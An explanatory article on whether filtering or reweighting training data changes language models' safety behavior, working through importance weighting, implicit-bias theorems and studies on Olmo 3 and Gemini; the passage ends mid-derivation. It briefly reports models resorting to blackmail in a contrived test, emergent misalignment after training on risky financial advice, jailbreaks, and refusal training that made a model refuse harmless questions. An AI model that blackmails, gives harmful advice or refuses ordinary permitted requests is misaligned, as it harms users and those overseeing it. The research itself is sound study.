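# Can reweighting or filtering training data reliably change the safety behavior of large models?

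## What reweighting and filtering do, and what counts as safety behavior

Language models learn from examples of text, so the choice of examples affects what they know and how they behave. Developers can filter the data by deleting some examples before training, or reweight it by keeping them all and making some count more than others. Both are routine. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) compared 11 technical reports on recent models and found data selection in all of them, while the weighting of individual examples appeared mainly in the later, smaller stages of training. Most of this work aims to improve data quality, for instance by removing duplicates and garbled pages. Using these methods to make a model safer is a narrower practice with less certain results.

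Suppose a developer finds that an assistant gives reckless financial advice and that its training data contains several thousand examples of such advice. The developer could delete those examples and train the model again. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 study of the open model Olmo 3, Rosser and Lee found that this remedy failed for most of the behaviors they tried, although they had expected it to work. Whether lowering the weight of the bad examples would work better depends on what a weight does.

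### Weights, repeats and deletions

During training a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss measures how badly it did: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training counts every example equally. Reweighting puts a number in front of each one:

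L(θ) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + w_Nℓ_N(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and wᵢ for that example's weight. Because the weight multiplies the loss, it also multiplies the gradient, which determines how the example changes the parameters. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 2 doubles it, and 0 removes it. Deleting an example is therefore the extreme case of reweighting, at least in the formula. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used this formula to fine-tune four open models, giving selected examples a weight of 2 or 0 and leaving the rest at 1.

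Statistics supplies a principled way to choose the weights. Let p(x) be how common an example of type x is in the training data, and q(x) how common it is in the target population, the one the model should serve. The importance weight is the ratio q(x)/p(x). Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the short derivation, in which p(x) cancels:

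E_p[ f(x) · q(x)/p(x) ] = ∫ f(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx = E_q[ f(x) ]

When f is the loss, minimizing the weighted loss on the training data is equivalent to minimizing the unweighted loss on the target data. This requires the training data to contain every type of example in the target data, because weighting can't add missing examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) warns that exact weights are numerically unstable when samples are small. A common fix is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which moves extreme weights closer to 1 but introduces some bias.

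A small example shows the arithmetic. A group makes up 10% of the training data but 50% of the target population, so its weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Everyone else makes up 90% of the data and the other 50% of the target, so their weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With 1,000 training examples, a developer can reach the same balance in three ways:

| Method | Small group (100 examples) | Large group (900 examples) |
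|---|---|---|
| No correction | counts as 100 | counts as 900 |
| Weighting | 100 × 5 = 500 | 900 × 0.56 ≈ 500 |
| Repeated sampling (1,000 draws) | 500 draws, about 5 per example | 500 draws, about 0.56 per example |
| Deletion | keeps all 100 | keeps 100, deletes 800 |

A safety filter fits the same scheme. Its target population contains no bad examples, so q(x) and the weight are both 0 for them.

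*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) confirms that, with two groups, weighting and repeated sampling give the same expected gradient. But models train on small random batches, where the gradient's variance matters as well as its average. If a batch holds eight examples from the table above, about 43% of batches under weighting contain nobody from the small group, and the others contain examples that count five times as much as normal. By the paper's formula, the small group contributes five times as much to the variance under weighting as under repeated sampling.

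Their demonstration used a toy problem with one parameter and two points where training could settle, the better one at 1 and the worse one at −1. A weighted run that started at 1.1 ended at the worse point, while a resampled run that started at 2.0 settled near the better one. This proves that the two methods can lead to different results, but it is little evidence of how often they do in a model with billions of parameters. Deletion differs from both because it leaves only 200 examples to learn from. Byrd and Lipton found that weights can lose their effect as training continues, while deleting part of a class kept its effect.

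A developer also has to decide which examples to change. Data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if one removed or reweighted a training example. One standard tool is the influence function. If f(θ) measures a behavior, such as the probability of giving a particular kind of answer, the score of example i is

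Iᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where H describes the curvature of the total loss. The score is positive when a slightly larger weight on the example should strengthen the behavior. "Slightly" is doing a lot of work in that sentence: the formula describes an infinitesimal change in weight, and deleting thousands of examples is not one. Simpler methods skip the calculus. Rosser and Lee, for instance, also had another language model read every training example and grade it.

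### The stages of training

The effect of changing the data depends heavily on the stage of training. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, in which the model learns only to continue what it reads. The model then goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and questions with answers, followed by a short stage on long documents.

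Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts and answers. The loss has the same form as before but is computed only on the answer; as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the prompt gives context and receives no gradient. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favor the better answer in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones.

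The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Midtraining varies more in size. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, usually shorter than the first and longer than the second. SmolLM3, another open model, was midtrained on 3.2 trillion tokens.

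The training stages also overlap more than their names suggest. In the data composition published by Ettinger and colleagues, about 14% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are instructions with answers or worked chains of reasoning, which one would expect to find in fine-tuning data. A developer who filters only the fine-tuning set leaves all of that material in place.

The size of the training set also affects how often examples are repeated. In pretraining, a model sees most documents once or a few times. Olmo 3's developers capped the repetition of web text at seven, and one sampling curve in their report discards the worst 40% of pages and repeats the best 5% seven times, which combines filtering and reweighting in a single step. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to go through many times. The sample configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes three passes, but *Data Repetition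 Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training updates, many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples beat fewer passes over a larger set. A model that sees an example many times can come close to fitting it exactly, which a model making a single pass through trillions of tokens usually cannot do, so a result from pretraining may not hold in fine-tuning, or the reverse.

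### Knowledge, refusal and traits

"Safety behavior" covers at least three things, and changing the training data can affect one without affecting the others. If a user asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, the model may not know the answer, or it may know and decline. It may also show a broader tendency, such as flattering the user or growing distressed, that would appear on many other subjects too.

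Knowledge is whether the model can do the harmful thing at all. Researchers usually measure it with an exam. WMDP, for example, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25%. The OLMo 2 model that Luo and colleagues used as a baseline scored about 62%. Such an exam does not test whether the model would help anyone do the harmful thing.

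Refusal is whether a model declines harmful requests. To measure it, researchers send the model a fixed set of these requests, have a person or another model judge each reply, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with. Some requests are plain, and others use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so careful studies also use a test such as XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

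Traits are harder to measure because there is no answer key. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and a scoring guide for each behavior, and had a language model grade the responses. The behaviors included heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* covers three traits of a Gemini model. For negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a grader rated the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10. For date confusion, they used 800 prompts asking it to summarize documents from 2026 and counted how often it doubted the date. For blackmail, they counted how often the model resorted to it in a highly contrived scenario. These results depend on the scenario and the grader, so they are best for comparing versions of one model on the same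 test.

The three targets can also distort each other's measurements. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points to a model's tendency to refuse as a confounder in tests of its values. If one version declines more questions than another, its values may appear to have changed when only its willingness to answer has. Knowledge exams have the same problem, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero.

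### Four tests of a reliable change

A lower score after retraining is, by itself, weak evidence of a reliable change in safety behavior. A reliable change should be larger than removing data at random would produce, survive further training, hold on prompts unlike those in the test set, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

Filtering experiments need random removal as a control because deleting any data changes a model. Rosser and Lee built a test case with a known source of harm by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, in 18.72% of replies. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.94%, although about half of the remaining data was still bad advice. A filter that scored 13.94% would improve on the original model but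 do no better than random deletion. An influence-function filter that deleted the same number of examples reached 12.15%. Each rate comes from 800 replies, so the 1.8-point gap between this filter and random deletion could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues guard against this by drawing several random sets, and they keep the order of the training data fixed so that reshuffling cannot explain a difference.

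Some selections do have a larger effect than random ones. Ai2's *olmo capability tracing* reports an experiment in which Olmo 3 unlearned the literary documents that had most influenced its social reasoning. The model's score on a social reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. However, the experiment tested an ability, not safety behavior, and it used unlearning after training rather than retraining without the documents.

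It matters whether a change in safety behavior survives later training, because the stage a developer filters is seldom the last one. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model through post-training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and then fell during DPO. Measuring only after SFT would have overestimated the gain. An open model has no definite last stage, since any user can download it and train it further.

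A test set made only of plain harmful requests can miss a change in safety behavior. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* reports that two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one after SFT and one after DPO, both refuse a plain harmful request. When the request also includes a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, the DPO checkpoint complies while the SFT checkpoint still refuses.

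An apparent improvement in safety behavior may reflect broader damage to the model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers in selected fine-tuning examples as refusals, the model's score on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but its XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 because it now also refused many harmless questions. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to have removed the model's tendency to cite ethical frameworks, a rare case of a filter outperforming random deletion. But they found that this training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and on every other behavior the model scored much as it had before fine-tuning.

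## Why weights stop mattering when a model fits all its data

A weight changes the result of training when a model has to trade one example off against another. Suppose the model is a single number c, and the training data consists of one example with the label +1 and one with the label −1. No value of c fits both. With squared loss, training minimizes

w₁(c − 1)² + w₂(c + 1)²

and the minimum is at c = (w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂), the weighted average of the labels. Equal weights give 0. Weights of 9 and 1 give 0.8, and c stays at 0.8 however long training continues.

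Large neural networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have enough capacity to fit every example in their training set. A model that does so with essentially no error has reached interpolation. Weights control which examples a model fits better at the expense of others, so they stop mattering once the model no longer has to make that trade-off.

### A two-point example

Take a linear model with three parameters, θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), whose prediction for an input x is θ·x. It has two training examples:

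x₁ = (1, 0, 0) with y₁ = 1

x₂ = (1, 1, 0) with y₂ = −1

Fitting x₁ requires θ₁ = 1. Fitting x₂ requires θ₁ + θ₂ = −1, so θ₂ must be −2. Neither example involves θ₃, so infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one the model learns. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, never changes θ₃, so if it starts from zero it ends at (1, −2, 0).

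With weights, the loss is w₁(θ₁ − 1)² + w₂(θ₁ + θ₂ + 1)². Both squares are zero at (1, −2, 0), so the loss is zero there whatever the weights. Gradient descent still ends at that point as long as both weights are positive. Weights of 9 and 1, which moved the one-number model's solution from 0 to 0.8, leave this model's solution unchanged.

Deleting x₂ does change the final model. Every step now points along (1, 0, 0), and training ends at (1, 0, 0). The resulting model predicts +1 at x₂, where the model trained on both examples predicts −1.

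Weights do affect a model's predictions before it fits all its data. Suppose each training step adds 0.1 · wᵢ · (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ) · xᵢ to θ for each example. With equal weights of 1, the prediction at x₂ after one step is −0.1, which already has the correct sign. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, it is +0.14, although it later falls to −1. If x₁ has a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of only 0.001, the prediction at x₂ is still about +0.98 after 100 steps, close to what it would be without x₂, and takes roughly 7,000 steps to fall below zero. A developer who stopped at step 100 would therefore conclude that a tiny weight works as well as deletion, even though its effect is almost gone by step 100,000.

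Deleting an example may have no effect either. If y₂ had been +1, the model trained on x₁ alone would still have predicted +1 at x₂, so removing x₂ would have changed nothing. The effect depends on what a model trained on the remaining data predicts for the deleted example.

### The proof for squared loss

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two-point example generalizes to linear models of any size. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) The proof assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a sum of multiples of the others. If the training error then goes to zero, the final parameters depend on the starting point and the training examples, but not on the weights. This holds even if the weights change during training, as in methods that keep raising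 the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst.

The proof is short. One step of weighted gradient descent with learning rate η is

θ_new = θ_old − η Σ wᵢ (θ_old·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The weight and the error in brackets are both numbers, so each step is a sum of multiples of the inputs. The total movement from the starting point is therefore also in the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums.

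Suppose that training could reach two different solutions that both fit the data, and call the difference between them v. Each solution minus the starting point lies in the span of the inputs, so v does too. Both solutions make the same prediction yᵢ on every training input xᵢ, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. It follows that v is at right angles to every sum of multiples of inputs, including v itself, so v·v = 0 and therefore v = 0. Training can therefore reach only one interpolating solution, which does not depend on the weights.

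It remains to show that training gets there. For fixed positive weights and a small enough learning rate, Zhai and colleagues show that every step shrinks the weighted loss F by at least a constant factor:

F_new ≤ (1 − η · w_min · λ_min) F_old

Here w_min is the smallest weight and λ_min is a positive number that depends only on the inputs. Halving the smallest weight halves the guaranteed convergence rate but doesn't change the solution that training converges to. If the weights change during training, the proof requires each one to converge to a value above zero.

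Because of that requirement, the theorem does not cover deletion. When w_min = 0, the factor becomes 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. An example with zero weight contributes nothing to any step, so its input drops out of the span and the model no longer has to fit its label. In the limit of long training, the result jumps when a weight reaches zero. In the two-point example, the prediction at x₂ is −1 for every positive weight and +1 for a weight of zero.

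Unlike the example weights, the starting point affects the result. If the two-point model starts from (0, 0, 5), it ends at (1, −2, 5), or at (1, 0, 5) without x₂. The 5 stays the same under both reweighting and deletion because neither example affects θ₃. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so in a model of this kind no choice among the fine-tuning examples could remove a tendency that lies outside their span.

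Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to very wide neural networks. Such a network isn't linear in its parameters, but if it is wide enough its parameters hardly move during training, and a linear approximation stays accurate throughout:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f₀(x)

Here θ₀ and f₀ are the parameters and the network before training. The gradients ∇f₀(xᵢ) take the place of the inputs, and the same argument applies. As the width grows, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' final predictions shrinks to zero on any test input of bounded size. This version also requires squared loss and example weights that converge to positive values.

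### Classification and the maximum margin

Language models train on a logarithmic loss, the kind used for classification, rather than squared loss. The logarithmic loss never reaches zero. In the simplest case there are two classes, with labels y = ±1. The margin of an example is m = y(θ·x), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is very close to e^(−m) for large margins. Once the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all the parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only the direction they grow in affects how the model classifies.

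Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that direction. Their theorem applies to linearly separable data, meaning that some linear model classifies every training example correctly. After t steps of gradient descent the parameters are

θ(t) = θ̂ ln t + ρ(t)

where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all data sets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates. The direction converges to that of θ̂, the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

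An example's pull on the parameters is proportional to e^(−m). As the parameters grow, examples far from the boundary lose their pull exponentially faster than those close to it, until only the closest ones matter. These are the support vectors. Multiplying an example's loss by a weight w changes its pull to

w · e^(−m) = e^(ln w) · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, the reduction is about 5.5, which is almost all of a margin of 6 but less than 1% of a margin of 600. In the formula for θ(t), the weight changes only the bounded remainder.

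A one-dimensional example shows how the effect of the weights fades and how quickly. The model ax + b is trained from zero on a positive example with weight 256 at x = 1 and a negative example with weight 1 at x = −1, using the loss e^(−m), where m is the margin. In the limit of small steps, the two margins are exactly ln(1 + 512t) and ln(1 + 2t), respectively, where t is now the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The boundary between the classes is at −b/a.

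| Training time t | Margin of the heavy example | Margin of the other example | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 5.3 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 9.9 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 14.5 | −0.16 |

Without weights, the boundary is at 0 from the start. With weights, it approaches 0 because the gap between the margins settles at 5.5 while both margins keep growing, but so slowly that it reaches −0.05 only at a training time of about 4 × 10²². Deleting the negative example instead leaves the boundary at −1 however long training runs.

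Soudry and colleagues show that convergence is this slow for almost all data sets, with the distance from the final direction shrinking like 1/ln t while the loss shrinks like 1/t. They also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data, which brought the average training loss to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If every example had the same margin, that loss would correspond to a margin of about 10, and a weight of 256 would still be equivalent to more than half of that margin. Zhai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on six images of digits for 10 million passes. The directions of the weighted and unweighted models still differed by about 0.06 when the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero and training halted.

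The fading that Byrd and Lipton observed prompted Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, to work out what weights do before the limit. Let every weight lie between 1/M and M. On linearly separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is then at most a constant times

(ln n + D(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ\* ln t)

where n is the number of examples and γ\* is the largest achievable margin. The vector p\* gives each example's share in determining the separator, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights, scaled to sum to 1, are from those shares. The ln t is there with or without weights, so the weights change neither the destination nor the 1/ln t rate. They do change the numerator. Weights that favor the hard examples near the boundary bring the model closer to the separator in the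 same number of steps, and Xu and colleagues saw this speed-up in small simulations. When they let a second model learn the weights during training, those weights favored hard examples early on and then drifted toward a single constant.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found the same pattern in a simplified overparameterized model. Weighting helped the model learn rare classes sooner but did not change the solution it eventually reached.

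Deleting examples can change the classifier that training converges to, because it can remove support vectors. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) points out that positive weights can't do this. If all the support vectors remain, though, deletion doesn't change the final classifier either. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, studied discarding examples from the larger of two classes until the classes are equal in size. If the data follows a bell curve, the larger class has more extreme examples, which push the boundary toward the smaller class, and discarding data moves it back. If the data is spread evenly between fixed bounds, both classes already reach those bounds, and discarding data makes no difference.

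### What the theorems leave open for language models

All these results describe where training ends if it runs long enough. Pretraining and much fine-tuning make too few passes through the data to get there, so weights may still have much of their effect when training stops. Developers can also preserve that effect by stopping early or changing the loss.

The assumption of near-linearity is harder to judge. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that very wide networks, whose parameters barely move, may not represent ordinary ones. Their linear approximation also fails for classification unless a penalty on parameter size stops the parameters from growing without limit. Xu and colleagues prove for some nonlinear networks that, as such a penalty shrinks to zero, the margin approaches its maximum whatever weights the training examples are given. But Soudry and colleagues note that a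 nonlinear network can have many solutions with the same maximum margin, so two runs with different weights could both reach it and still respond differently to a new prompt.

The training algorithm also matters. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam fitted all the data but, unlike gradient descent, did not converge to the maximum-margin separator. Results for a related adaptive method suggest that its final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. If so, the weights might also have a lasting effect, but these theorems don't establish whether they do.

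Language data most clearly violates the assumption that a model can fit every example. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary next-token probabilities exactly in at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. With 7 billion parameters and a 100,000-token vocabulary, that is about 70,000 contexts, a tiny fraction of those in a pretraining set with trillions of tokens. A context that always has the same continuation is much easier to fit, because the model only has to make one token very likely. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a nearly perfect fit to a small fine-tuning set.

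Even a model with unlimited capacity could not drive the loss on ordinary text to zero, because the same words can have several continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" might follow. The paper proves that in a linear model with enough capacity, training matches the relative probabilities of such continuations to their frequencies in the data. That part of the solution stays finite, so weights have a permanent effect on it. Suppose three training answers to a prompt begin with "Sorry" and one begins with "Sure". The fitted model gives "Sorry" a probability of 75%. If the fourth answer has a weight of 3, that probability falls to 50% and stays there. The same thing happens in the one-number model when one input has two labels. A prompt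 that appears only once, with a single answer, has no such conflict, so the effect of its weight can still fade if the developer makes enough passes through the data.

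## When weights keep their effect

A developer can keep example weights from losing their effect by stopping training early, by keeping the model from fitting every example, or by changing the loss. The weights also keep their effect when the data contains conflicting answers to the same prompt.

### Stopping early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis worked out how weights affect training before their effect fades, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model sorts examples into four classes, two common and two rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. Each training example has its own list of trainable numbers, which a shared linear layer turns into a prediction. No example is inherently harder than another, so only the class sizes affect the order of learning.

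The model has to learn three distinctions: between the two common classes, between common and rare classes, and between the two rare classes. Each distinction has a strength σᵢ (a singular value of the matrix of labels), which is larger when more examples show it. If training starts from very small parameters, the model learns each distinction quite suddenly, at time

Tᵢ = 1/(σᵢλᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the effective weight on the distinction, which is 1 in unweighted training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis made the weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size. With R = 10, a rare example then weighs about 3.2 times as much as a common one, and the learning times are:

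| Distinction | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Between common and rare classes | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the rare classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the model takes about 3.2 times as long to learn to separate the rare classes as the common ones, but with weights it learns both at the same time. The weights affect only the timing, so both runs reach the same end point. A developer would find a large benefit from weighting if both runs were stopped at time 0.5, but none if they were stopped at time 2.

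By the same formula, weights inversely proportional to class size, rather than to its square root, would make the model learn to separate the rare classes 3.2 times sooner than the common ones.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar pattern in a small image classifier. They trained it on 220 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images of each common digit and 10 of each rare one, and this time used the full inverse-frequency weights. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. At 64 images per step, that is roughly 20 passes through the data instead of 53. The timing depended on which digits were rare, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but weighting sped up the learning of rare digits in every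 combination they tried.

A developer can also reduce the weights partway through training, because the benefit comes early. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) tested this on translation models by repeating examples from languages with little data heavily at first and less often later. The models learned those languages faster, and the later reduction limited overfitting.

The optimizer affects how much later a model learns rare material than common material, and so how much delay reweighting can correct. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), small language models trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent tokens faster with Muon, a newer optimizer, than with Adam or plain gradient descent. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In a simplified model of learning facts, one step of Muon treats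 common and rare facts evenly, while one step of gradient descent favors the common ones. If a model already learns rare material on time because of its optimizer, reweighting the data probably helps less.

### Keeping the model from fitting everything

Regularization discourages a model from fitting its data exactly, usually through a penalty on large parameters. The two-point example from the previous section shows how strong the penalty has to be. That model could fit both points perfectly, so weights of 9 and 1 did not change where it ended. Adding a penalty of μ(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) to its loss gives these final predictions:

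| Penalty μ | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Prediction at x₁ (label +1) | Prediction at x₂ (label −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.97 | −0.98 |
| 0.01 | 9 and 1 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

With the small penalty, the weights hardly matter because the model still fits both points almost perfectly. The large penalty prevents the model from fitting either point well, so the weights determine which one it fits better. Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that the weighted model ends up close to the unweighted one unless regularization is strong enough to lower training performance significantly.

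Another way to limit the fit is to train only a small part of the model. In last-layer retraining, a developer freezes a network and retrains only its final linear layer on new data. If there are more examples than inputs to that layer, it often cannot separate the classes perfectly, and weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyzed this case for two bell-shaped classes and squared loss. Let δ be the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples, and let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common classes. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

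ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

The first term is the usual importance weight, and the second corrects for limited data. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 but the correct one is 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalize the errors. Weights therefore become less effective gradually, well before the layer has enough inputs to fit all the training data. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier, they also found that the best weight was larger when they used fewer examples.

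LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning language models through small added matrices, probably doesn't have the same advantage. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples at a time. The added matrices had about 2.6 billion parameters, far more than the number of examples. Across the dense models they tested, LoRA also achieved a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning did, so it doesn't seem to restrict the fit much.

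### Changing the loss

With the usual logarithmic loss, a weight w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from an example's margin, and that constant becomes negligible as margins grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the loss's exponential tail and replaced it with a polynomial one. For large margins m, their loss is essentially 1/m^α, where α is a positive number. A weight then acts as a division:

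w/m^α = 1/(m/w^(1/α))^α

Dividing a margin by a constant has the same proportional effect whether the margin is 6 or 600. Wang and colleagues prove that on linearly separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimizes the sum of wᵢ/mᵢ^α, where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin, so the weights affect the final classifier.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with weights of 256 and 1, the boundary drifted back toward 0 under the exponential loss. With the polynomial loss and α = 1, the two margins settle at a ratio of 256^(1/3), or about 6.35, and the boundary stays at −0.73.

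Because of that cube root, Wang and colleagues prove good results for weights close to τ³, instead of the usual τ, when one class is τ times as common as the other. A 10-to-1 imbalance would need a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In their experiments, they raised the usual weights only to the power 1.5 or 2 because higher powers made training unstable.

The polynomial loss was tested on two image tasks. One was telling cats from dogs in data with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was identifying hair color in photographs whose smallest group had 33 examples. Training continued after every network had reached 100% training accuracy. Weights barely changed the results with the ordinary loss. When both losses were weighted, the polynomial loss gave test accuracy up to 9 percentage points higher than the ordinary loss. Stopping training early with the ordinary loss also restored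 much of the benefit of weights.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, kept the exponential tail but scaled the margin inside it. For two classes, their vector-scaling loss is

ℓ = ω · ln(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δm))

where each class has its own ω, ι and Δ. The factor ω is an ordinary weight. The term ι shifts the margin by a constant, so its effect fades in the same way. The factor Δ multiplies the margin, and its effect lasts. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models the ratio of the two classes' margins ends up set by the inverse ratio of their Δ values. In the one-dimensional example, giving the positive class a Δ of 1/3 and the negative class a Δ of 1 would leave the boundary at −0.5.

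Early in training, a small Δ hurts the class it is meant to help, because it has the same effect on the gradient as a small weight. Kini and colleagues therefore use ι to offset the early harm. The extra settings take work to tune. When Wang and colleagues tried this loss on cats and dogs, the published settings gave 58.6% accuracy. A wider search raised accuracy by ten points, slightly above that of their own loss.

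Both losses were designed for classifiers. A language model has to output accurate probabilities as well as rank its options, so a developer would probably need to change either loss before using it to train a language model.

### Deleting examples or weighting them

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, deleting examples from a large group and up-weighting a small one minimize the same loss, because each group's weight cancels its share of the data. With limited data, either method can outperform the other.

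When a model fits all its training data, deleting examples can work better than reweighting them, because deletion can move a maximum-margin boundary that positive weights leave in place. Suppose two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, with 10,000 examples in one and 100 in the other. The most extreme of 10,000 draws lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. The boundary lies halfway between the classes' closest points, so it sits about 0.67 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Deleting 9,900 random examples from the larger class returns the boundary, on average, to the midpoint between the class means. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe such data as heavy-tailed, although their theorems cover bell curves and similar distributions, which statisticians would normally call light-tailed.

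Deletion does worse than weighting when data is scarce and the model can't fit it all. In the last-layer example with δ = 0.2 and a 20% rare class, balancing the classes by deletion leaves 40% of the examples, which raises δ to 0.5. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas in *Thumb on the Scale* give an error of 5.5% in each class with the best weight and 9.1% with deletion.

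Both methods fail if the developer cannot tell which examples belong to which group. Suppose two rare groups each make up 2% of the data, two common groups each make up 48%, and 10% of the labels separating rare from common are wrong. About 73% of the examples labeled rare then come from a common group, because there are far more common examples to mislabel. Deletion should raise each rare group to 25% of the data, but by the formula in the 2024 paper it raises each to only about 7%, and the errors affect up-weighting equally.

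### Conflicting answers

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the same harmful request 100 times, with 95 compliant answers and 5 refusals. Let r be the model's probability of refusing, and let w be the weight on each refusal. The loss on the choice between refusing and complying is

L(r) = −5w ln r − 95 ln(1 − r)

and it is lowest at

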